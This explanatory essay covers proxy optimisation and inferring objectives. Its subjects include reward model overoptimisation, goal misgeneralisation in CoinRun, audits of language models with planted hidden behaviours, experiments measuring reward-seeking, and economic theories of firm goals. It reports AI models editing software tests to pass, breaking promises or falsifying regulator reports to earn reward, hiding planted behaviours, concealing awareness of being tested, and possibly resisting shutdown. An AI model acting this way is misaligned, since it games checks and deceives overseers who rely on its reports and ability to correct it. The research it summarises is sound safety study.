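Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how pursuing a measure can damage the goal it stands for. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They could then optimise against a small model and check the gold score at every stage.

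One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured how far this shifts the model's answers from where they began, using a quantity called KL divergence, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which means choosing among about 150 answers, and falls back to where it started at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. They settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a different formula.

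Gao and colleagues think that noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, and that extremal failure explains most of the later decline. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for models that were.

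Later work has shown that the decline isn't bound to happen. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n and similar methods, the true score has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. Although they call the rise and fall inevitable, their theorem also allows the true score to keep rising, to fall and then rise, or to fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case with no decline. If a proxy is always too high by the same amount, it still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation finds.

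The problem remains when developers train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the results of such methods get worse in a similar way when the model moves far enough from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons help, but not by what rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true score grows roughly in proportion to

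√(the smaller of log M and K).

The logarithm arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. A developer can at most find the best of those, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. In the idealised version of this rule, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons. The rule also suggests letting a model move until K is roughly log M, since a much smaller K wastes information and a much larger one risks over-optimising.

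In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and much smaller ones were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. For the smallest reward model, the square-root rule explained 99% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57% for a straight line. A logarithm fit almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for a square root. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the choices.

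Human judges may choose an answer that only looks good, but neither experiment includes this error, because a gold model is always right about its own preferences. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves don't include this gap between what judges choose and what people want.

### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to change the proxy before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the true value that a little more spending on it would add. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, extra spending buys four times as much beauty as happiness, so a supervisor should switch the proxy from happiness to beauty. The optimiser then moves back towards (3.32, 3.32), where the two sensitivities are equal. The supervisor has to stop it there, or it will continue to (0, 4.25).

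This works if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with how often the supervisor checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without the first assumption, the only safe instruction is to switch the optimiser off at once. Neth objects that the supervisor has to measure beauty and know how much it is worth, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

AI developers can collect new human comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same amount of optimisation by reinforcement learning into k rounds would add βd log k to the true score, assuming the formula stays the same in each round. Retraining counteracts the decline in the true score at high levels of optimisation, but doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise.

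Another remedy is to use several proxies. The ferry company could track breakdowns and winter sailings as well as profit. This protects whatever the new measures cover, but if the company combines them into one score, the theorem still applies to the rest. Maximising a score that tracks ninety-nine features out of a hundred drives the last one to its minimum. Developers also train several reward models and look for answers that all of them rate highly, which Aouad and colleagues list among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but their agreement means little if they all learned from the same judges that long answers are good.

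Neth is more hopeful about stopping early. The supervisor only needs to notice when true value starts to fall, not measure it, and can then stop and look for a better proxy. Noticing the fall can still be difficult. A ferry company that skips engine overhauls may save money for two years before the first breakdown. Service may also get worse because the island's population is shrinking, in which case stopping would achieve nothing. The supervisor must also be able to stop, and a contract, a law or an AI system that resists shutdown might prevent that. Khalaf and colleagues have an algorithm that finds the best stopping point for methods like best-of-n, but it needs a sample of answers with their true scores.

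The last remedy is to keep the system close to behaviour that people already find acceptable. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers picture normal behaviour and pick a measure that goes with good results there. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. By their definition, *reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

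In one simulation, a few self-driving cars shared a motorway with human drivers. The goal was short journeys for everyone, and the proxy was average speed. In normal traffic, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But the cars that learned to maximise average speed blocked the slip road, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the drivers waiting to join it didn't move at all.

People hardly ever park on a slip road, so a penalty for unusual behaviour should prevent this. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

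true gain ≥ (proxy gain − D√(1 − r²)) / r.

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, D measures how far the system has moved from the situations and actions normal under that policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and D = 1.2, the true gain is at least 0.35. If D is 2 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the system may have done harm.

D has to cover the situations a system ends up in as well as its choices, as a simulation of diabetes treatment showed. The proxy in that simulation put too much weight on the price of insulin. When a policy gave slightly less insulin each time, each dose looked almost normal, but the patients' blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward in thousands, where closer to zero is better.

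| Policy | Traffic | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

These results are impressive, but they show each method at the penalty strength that worked best, and Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to find that strength. A designer who doesn't know the true reward would have to guess r and rely on the theory to set the strength from it.

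*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a system to perform best under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. This gives a slightly better guarantee (0.40 instead of 0.35 in the first example above), and the system performed better in the paper's experiments when the true reward was unfavourable. The method still assumes a value for r, and the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be in situations that never arise under the base policy.

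### What restraint hides

Keeping a system close to normal behaviour makes it safer, but it also makes its objective harder to infer. Cars whose objective is a high average speed and cars whose objective is short journeys for everyone will drive in much the same way as long as both are penalised for not driving like people, so their behaviour will rarely show which objective they have. If someone removes the penalty, the cars pursuing average speed will block the slip road. That would be strong evidence of their objective, but it would come only after drivers were already stuck.

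Sometimes an agent's behaviour reveals its real objective before it does any harm. At (2, 2) in Neth's example, there are resources to spare. An agent that cares about both happiness and beauty will spend them on both, while one that cares only about happiness will spend them all on happiness. True value rises either way. The reported figure for happiness also rises in both cases, so an observer has to look at beauty to tell the agents apart, and the proxy left beauty out because it was hard to measure.

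## Experiments on AI systems whose objective is known

Researchers can check whether an observer has correctly inferred an AI system's objective, because they can build the system themselves, whereas someone who infers a ferry company's objective from its sailings may never find out whether they were right. The researchers choose the reward the system trains on, or give it a particular tendency, and then compare the observer's conclusion with what they put in. When needed, they can also create situations in which different possible objectives would lead to different behaviour.

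### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the game with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

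Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. Nothing was wrong with the reward, which was given for reaching the coin and not for reaching the end of the level. But in training the two had always happened together, as with the red doors in the maze that Hubinger and colleagues imagined.

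An agent that runs to the end of every level will pick up many coins on the way, so a high coin count doesn't show that coins are its objective. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way, and the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

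The agents' behaviour fit two possible objectives, "move right" and "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish between them. An agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right.

The system's internals suggested a different objective. These agents have an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps to train the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. Someone who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

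Even saying that the agents have the objective "move right" may claim too much. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't show that the agents search for plans that serve an objective of their own. So moving right is a behavioural objective, which even a bottle cap has, and it could be a well-practised habit.

In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The designers could have wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and the training reward fits both, so knowing the reward doesn't settle whether choosing the gem was a mistake.

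The agent Thorstad mentions, which collected keys for their own sake, also comes from this work. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

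Designers can prevent this kind of failure by including a few training cases where the intended objective and its rival lead to different behaviour. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level. More variety was needed in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. The agent kept heading for the top right corner until training had placed the cheese across quite a large region around that corner. Designers also have to think of the rival objective in advance, or vary the right thing by luck.

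### A wrong goal or a lack of skill

An agent that misses the coin may have a different objective, or it may just play badly. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate these explanations on a small grid. They calculated how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for a target square, averaged over all possible targets. They compared this with the probability of the same path if the agent were following fixed rules with no target.

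One agent reliably walked to where its goal had been during training, even though the goal had moved. The calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was over 99.9%. Another agent had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Its probability was about 7%. The method works here because there are few squares to consider, but it quickly becomes impractical for large or complicated environments.

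For language models, Everitt and colleagues instead measure an agent's goal-directedness relative to its own abilities. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary of this work, goal-directedness measured this way generalises across tasks, as it should if it is a property of the model rather than of one test.

The language model that picked up a useless key in 17% of runs shows why ability matters. It could clearly navigate, since it reached the goal square in 98.9% of those runs. Unlike the CoinRun agents, it also had no favourite direction. Its performance didn't change significantly when Arghal and colleagues, in a separate test, rotated or reflected the mazes or swapped the start and the goal.

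The remaining possibility is that the model didn't realise the key was useless. An experimenter could check this by asking the model whether there is a door to open in each maze. If it nearly always answers correctly and still fetches the key, a lack of understanding probably doesn't explain its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't always override this association.

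### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In all the experiments discussed so far, the people who interpreted the behaviour also knew how they had trained the agent. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave the interpretation to people who didn't know. The researchers planted an objective in a language model by training it on documents about what reward models supposedly prefer, and the model began to behave in the ways those documents described. Four teams then tried to discover the objective with various auditing tools, and three succeeded.

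This is encouraging, but it covers one objective in one model, and the teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for AI investigators to examine. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some models favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others give only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic. Further training made all the models less likely to admit to their planted behaviour.

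The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and it usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
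|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote varied pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that got the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from a standard auditing program | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

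The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, and in each of them another AI model generates varied inputs. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, such tools did no better than chat, partly because it used them poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

Pushing the models towards honesty did harm because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads. The conversation records caused a similar problem. With them, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. But the records did help it notice that a model deferred to users who were wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

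The investigator's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations in which an assistant showed it. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the more effective training against confession. In the hardest group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

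The best tool succeeded over 80% of the time on the models trained on documents. It works by having a model continue a piece of text, so it suits models that were trained on text describing their behaviour. Some of its success may come from recovering that training material, which a developer's own model might not have in the same form.

Tools that read models' internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by more than three points on the models that best resisted confessing. The tools sometimes produced the right clue. In one case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers, and a tool picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

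Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions, one of them correct, would still have to work out which one. However, the investigator was a small model, and a more capable one might use the clues better.

Most of these behaviours also aren't objectives. A model that becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on needn't be trying to achieve anything. The model that favours Russia's interests is closer to having a goal, but its slant in policy discussions could be a habit of writing. To establish that it has a goal, an auditor would have to see the model serve those interests in situations unlike its training, by means it hadn't practised, and drop the slant where it wouldn't help those interests. AuditBench tests whether investigators can find a hidden tendency, which is necessary but not enough to establish a goal.

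### Pursuing the reward or the task

A model trained by reinforcement learning may acquire the objective its developers intended, or the objective of getting approval from its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. This is the most important pair of objectives to tell apart, and one of the hardest, because both kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

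The CoinRun remedy of putting coins in new places separates the coin from the end of the level, but no choice of levels can separate wanting coins from wanting reward, because the coin brings a reward wherever it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model which correctly predicts how it will be graded will score well on whatever its developers add to the training.

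Researchers tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They took two copies of the model and trained each further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy uses the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

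Højmark and colleagues measured this with a gap:

gap = (how often a copy uses style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (how often it uses style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with users. The styles differed only in matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better.

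The documents have to describe both parties, because the method failed in early trials where they described only one. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Telling the model in its instructions what the grader wants doesn't work well either, because capable models may suspect a test. When GPT-5.5 was told that users and the grader wanted different things, it interpreted the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users wanted.

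Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models that they had trained to have known objectives: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three objectives correctly. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly.

They attribute this to the model, which started out leaning towards the grader and had learned its new objective less thoroughly than the others. That may be right, but if they had not known the model's objective, they would have read the same score as a sign of reward-seeking. The score had at least moved towards users compared with the original model's. This suggests the method is more reliable for measuring how a model changes than for measuring how far it favours the grader in absolute terms.

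They tested four *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved at different points in training, from a run that made OpenAI's o3 more capable and included no safety training. Their main result is that, across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set any two of those other parties against each other, how far the checkpoints favoured one over the other changed much less.

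The next experiment used honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. The other had read that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
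|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the higher rate, so it behaved much like a model that expects a reward for finishing. It became honest when it learned that the grader, rather than the leadership, wanted honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

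This is stronger evidence about an objective than the CoinRun experiments provide, because the experimenters addressed the problem of unknown beliefs, which Bellot and colleagues identified, by setting the beliefs themselves and observing the resulting behaviour.

The method also detected models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing software tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version on short programming tasks. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so both models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

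The evidence about how training changes models comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change. A new model might show no gap either because it doesn't follow the grader or because it failed to absorb the documents.

The online essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to work out when training would favour reward-seeking. On each attempt at a task, an AI either reasons about how to get the reward or uses task-specific skills, and training strengthens whichever does better. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate once the tasks are varied enough, even if it was rare at the start, provided that reasoning about the reward has an early advantage and that what the AI learns from it carries over to other tasks at least as well as the task-specific skills do.

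If this is right, the variety that stops an agent from running past coins could also encourage it to pursue reward. But the essay's argument is purely mathematical, with no experiments, and its author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that skill at a task doesn't help an AI that is reasoning about the reward. One reader also objected that the essay treats planning ahead and seeking to influence the reward process as the same thing. A health assistant rewarded for raising its user's step count could plan far ahead to do so without ever considering the reward signal itself.

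A test of this sort is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they know someone is checking. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

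### Looking inside the model

If behaviour depends on both beliefs and goals, reading beliefs directly would make goals easier to infer. Arghal and colleagues tried to read what the maze-solving model believed was on each square. They used a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something from a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

The best probe identified roughly 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been good moves in the maze the probe read from the model's activations. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

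The figure probably overstates the case. The model has only four possible moves, and in an open maze two of them are often equally good, so some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. The real maze also predicted more of the model's moves than the map from the probe did (about 87% against 82.5%).

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. When Arghal and colleagues tried this, the model's choices shifted only when they altered every layer at once. They also used their probes only on mazes without keys, so the probes can't explain why the model pursued a useless key.

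Researchers at Anthropic got a clearer result from Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from other tasks, and unspoken reasoning about graders became more common during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So the model was using that representation to earn reward, which the researchers could not have established from its success alone.

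Other internal signals help catch misbehaviour but reveal less about its motive. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect a clear signal while a model is cheating for reward. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The same signal could also appear both in a model that pursues reward and in one that cheats from habit.

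Probes detect only what they were trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a more open-ended method. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The two are trained together, which rewards descriptions that preserve more of the information. In Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

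AI investigators with this tool did better than those without it at examining a deliberately misaligned model, even when they couldn't see its training data. Internal tools may therefore have done poorly in AuditBench because the ones available then were weaker. But this tool is trained to produce descriptions from which the activations can be rebuilt, whether or not those descriptions are true, so the researchers check important findings with other methods.

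Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of models' internal mechanisms. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of that reasoning. The team already uses tools that turn models' internal activity into text, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

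Others are more optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the units examined in one language model have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an important advance but rejects claims that interpretability is nearly solved. Knowing what each part of a model responds to would help in tracing how the model reaches a decision, but it wouldn't identify the objective by itself, just as a list of the ferry company's departments and their duties wouldn't show what the company is trying to achieve.

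Evidence from a model's internals can show that it represents its grader and that this affects its behaviour. It is harder to show whether the model pursues the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a way to stop its developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

Højmark and colleagues' method could in principle be adapted to test whether a model wants scores for themselves or only for protection, just as closing the repair yard tests whether a ferry company wants repairs or vouchers. Experimenters could teach one copy of a model that its scores no longer affect what happens to it. A model that wanted scores only for protection would then have no reason to earn them. One that wanted them for themselves would keep earning them, but so would one acting from habit. The test depends on the model believing what it has been taught,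 and the researchers expect that more capable models may notice the change to their beliefs and hide their preferences.

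## What companies' choices show about profit, size and control

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit, although they know that few managers make the calculations found in textbooks. A common defence is that competition drives out firms that fall far short of maximum profit, so the survivors behave as if they maximised it, whatever their managers intend.

The economist Milton Friedman (1953) gave this argument its best-known form. Managers may go by habit or even chance, he argued, but a firm whose behaviour happens to come close to maximising expected returns will prosper and expand, while others lose resources. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which are densest where the light is best, as if each had picked its position to catch the most sun, and to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion. Friedman therefore saw little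 use in asking managers for their reasons. He likened it to testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

Friedman's claim is only about a firm's behavioural objective. Unlike Dennett, he doesn't treat successful prediction as enough to make a goal real, since he doesn't think that leaves want sunlight.

### Survival takes less than maximum profit

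Friedman's argument resembles an earlier one by the economist Armen Alchian, but Alchian claimed less. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms survive if they make a positive profit and disappear if they keep making losses. They have to do better than their actual competitors but needn't do as well as they possibly could, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing.

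He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict where the traffic will be without knowing the drivers' plans.

The same reasoning works for wages. Suppose wages rise and every manager says they won't change their workforce. Firms that already use more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. The theory of profit maximisation predicts this change, and it happens even though no manager responded to the higher wages.

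Long survival isn't good evidence of skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who met only those players might look for an explanation other than luck. To judge whether a hundred-year-old company owes its age to luck, we would need to know how many companies started out and what risks they took.

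Alchian also thought that "maximise profit" was not a usable instruction when the future is uncertain. Suppose the ferry company can choose between a certain profit of £1 million and an even chance of £2.5 million or nothing. The gamble has the higher average profit, but it could leave the company with nothing. The choice depends on the company's attitude to risk, which the goal of maximising profit doesn't specify. Two companies that care only about profit could therefore make opposite choices.

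Later economists often read more into the paper. A biography of Alchian on the economics website Econlib credits him with the view that surviving firms will be those that came close to maximising profit, by luck or by design. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim the paper as support.

The stronger reading holds only if selection is fast and the environment is stable. If a firm that maximises profit grows 1% a year faster than a rival that doesn't, it will take about seventy years to double in size relative to the rival, and by then the best way to run a ferry will have changed. For a similar reason, Alchian doubted that firms could find the best policy by trial and error. He compared them to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never reach the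 top of the heap.

### Sales, power or a good enough result

Managers have some room to pursue other goals if their firm can survive on less than the maximum profit. William Baumol proposed in 1959 that large firms maximise sales, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders. Such a firm should react differently to a fixed charge than one that maximises profit, even though both want customers.

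Suppose that at a fare of £p the ferry company carries 100 − p thousand passengers a year, and that each passenger costs it £20. In thousands of pounds, its annual profit is

(p − 20)(100 − p) − fixed costs.

With fixed costs of £400,000, the company's profit is highest at a fare of £60. Its revenue is highest at £50, where its profit is £1.1 million. Suppose its shareholders will accept no less than that profit. The harbour board then introduces an annual fee of £75,000, which is the same however many passengers the company carries.

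| What the company maximises | Fare before the fee | Fare after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | £60 | £60 |
| Sales, with a profit of at least £1.1 million | £50 | £55 |

The fee reduces profit by the same amount at every fare, so a company that maximises profit has no reason to change its fare. One that maximises sales must give up some passengers to get its profit back to £1.1 million.

Herbert Simon argued that managers rarely maximise anything. Instead, they set a level of performance that they consider good enough and look for improvements only when they fall short of it. If the ferry company is content with £1.1 million, the fee will prompt it to act, perhaps by raising the fare. So a higher fare shows that the company wasn't maximising profit but doesn't distinguish Baumol's theory from Simon's. If the harbour board later drops the fee, Baumol's company will cut its fare to win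 back passengers. Simon's will probably leave the fare alone, since its results are now better than they need to be.

Other economists have argued that organisations seek power. In the opinion essay *Pursuing Profits—or Power?*, Boyce (2013) describes two from opposite political sides. William Niskanen held that public officials try to maximise their agency's budget because salary, reputation, patronage and power tend to come with it. John Kenneth Galbraith complained that economists had lost touch with reality by leaving power out, and saw similar bureaucracies at General Motors and the US Department of Transportation.

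Boyce thinks that corporations sometimes put power before profit. He argues that everyone's profits can grow at once, while one person's gain in power is another's loss. The two motives therefore conflict when a policy would make the whole economy richer but narrow the gap between the business elite and everyone else. He argues that better public education is such a policy, and that the elite's lack of enthusiasm for it shows that they care more about power.

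Boyce's example of car regulation is less convincing. Carmakers passed the cost of seat belts and catalytic converters on to customers without losing profit margin, so he suggests that they fought the rules because executives dislike taking orders. But more expensive cars usually mean fewer sales, and a company that earns the same margin on fewer cars makes less profit. We would therefore expect carmakers to resist the rules whether their motive was profit or a dislike of taking orders.

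In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March rejected the search for one objective. They described a firm as a coalition whose members want different things and bargain over what it will do. Managers often leave the conflicts unresolved and deal with one demand at a time.

Such a firm may have no objective, even if everyone in it has one. Suppose the ferry company's three directors vote on how to use some spare money.

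| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | New boat | Pier repairs | Cash reserve |
| Maintenance | Pier repairs | Cash reserve | New boat |
| Finance | Cash reserve | New boat | Pier repairs |

Two of the three directors prefer the boat to the pier, two prefer the pier to the reserve, and two prefer the reserve to the boat. An outsider who saw those three votes in different years would find a loop of the kind that Houthakker and Afriat ruled out for shoppers. No ranking of the options explains the company's choices, although each director has a consistent ranking. To predict the next decision, the outsider would have to know which options were being considered and which directors were present.

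### Founders who stay in charge

Founders of new companies often have to choose between control and growth. They need money from investors and skill from experienced recruits, but both groups usually want a say in how the company is run. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, measured what happens to companies whose founders keep control, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups from 2005 to 2012.

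He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. He measured the company's value by the price investors paid for its shares in the latest round of financing. About half the companies had answered the survey more than once, so he could compare each of these with itself over time. This removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as how good the original idea was.

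Companies were worth less when their founders had more control. Wasserman reports that each extra point of control went with a fall in value of 17.1% when each company was compared with itself, and 22.0% in the full sample. These figures are slightly too high, because they measure how much more a company was worth with one point less control. His results are differences in logarithms of 0.158 and 0.199, which correspond to falls of 14.6% and 18.0%. The link between control and lower value was absent in companies up to two years old and clear from the third year onwards.

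These founders' choices don't prove that they wanted control more than money, because a founder's wealth depends on their share of the company as well as its value. Suppose a founder owns 60% of a company worth £10 million, a stake of £6 million. If giving up a point of control raised the company's value to £11.7 million but cut the founder's share to 45%, the stake would fall to about £5.3 million. Even a founder who wanted only money would then keep control. Wasserman leaves the effect on founders' own stakes to later research.

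Causation could also run the other way. Investors compete to join a company that is doing well and ask for board seats when they do, so success may lead founders to lose control. Wasserman says he doesn't assume either direction in his tests. His measure of value may make the link look stronger, because it changes only when the company raises new money, which is also when new investors are likely to join the board. Some founders may have wanted investors and found none, and others may have stayed because they overestimated their ability to run a larger firm.

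The paper's account of one founder is more revealing than its averages. Lew Cirne started the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five board seats. The board then replaced him as chief executive. Wily later sold for $375 million, and Cirne admitted that he could never have created so much value himself, but he still regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement. At his next company, New Relic, he used his own money for as long as he could and made sure that he controlled the board, even if that meant slower growth.

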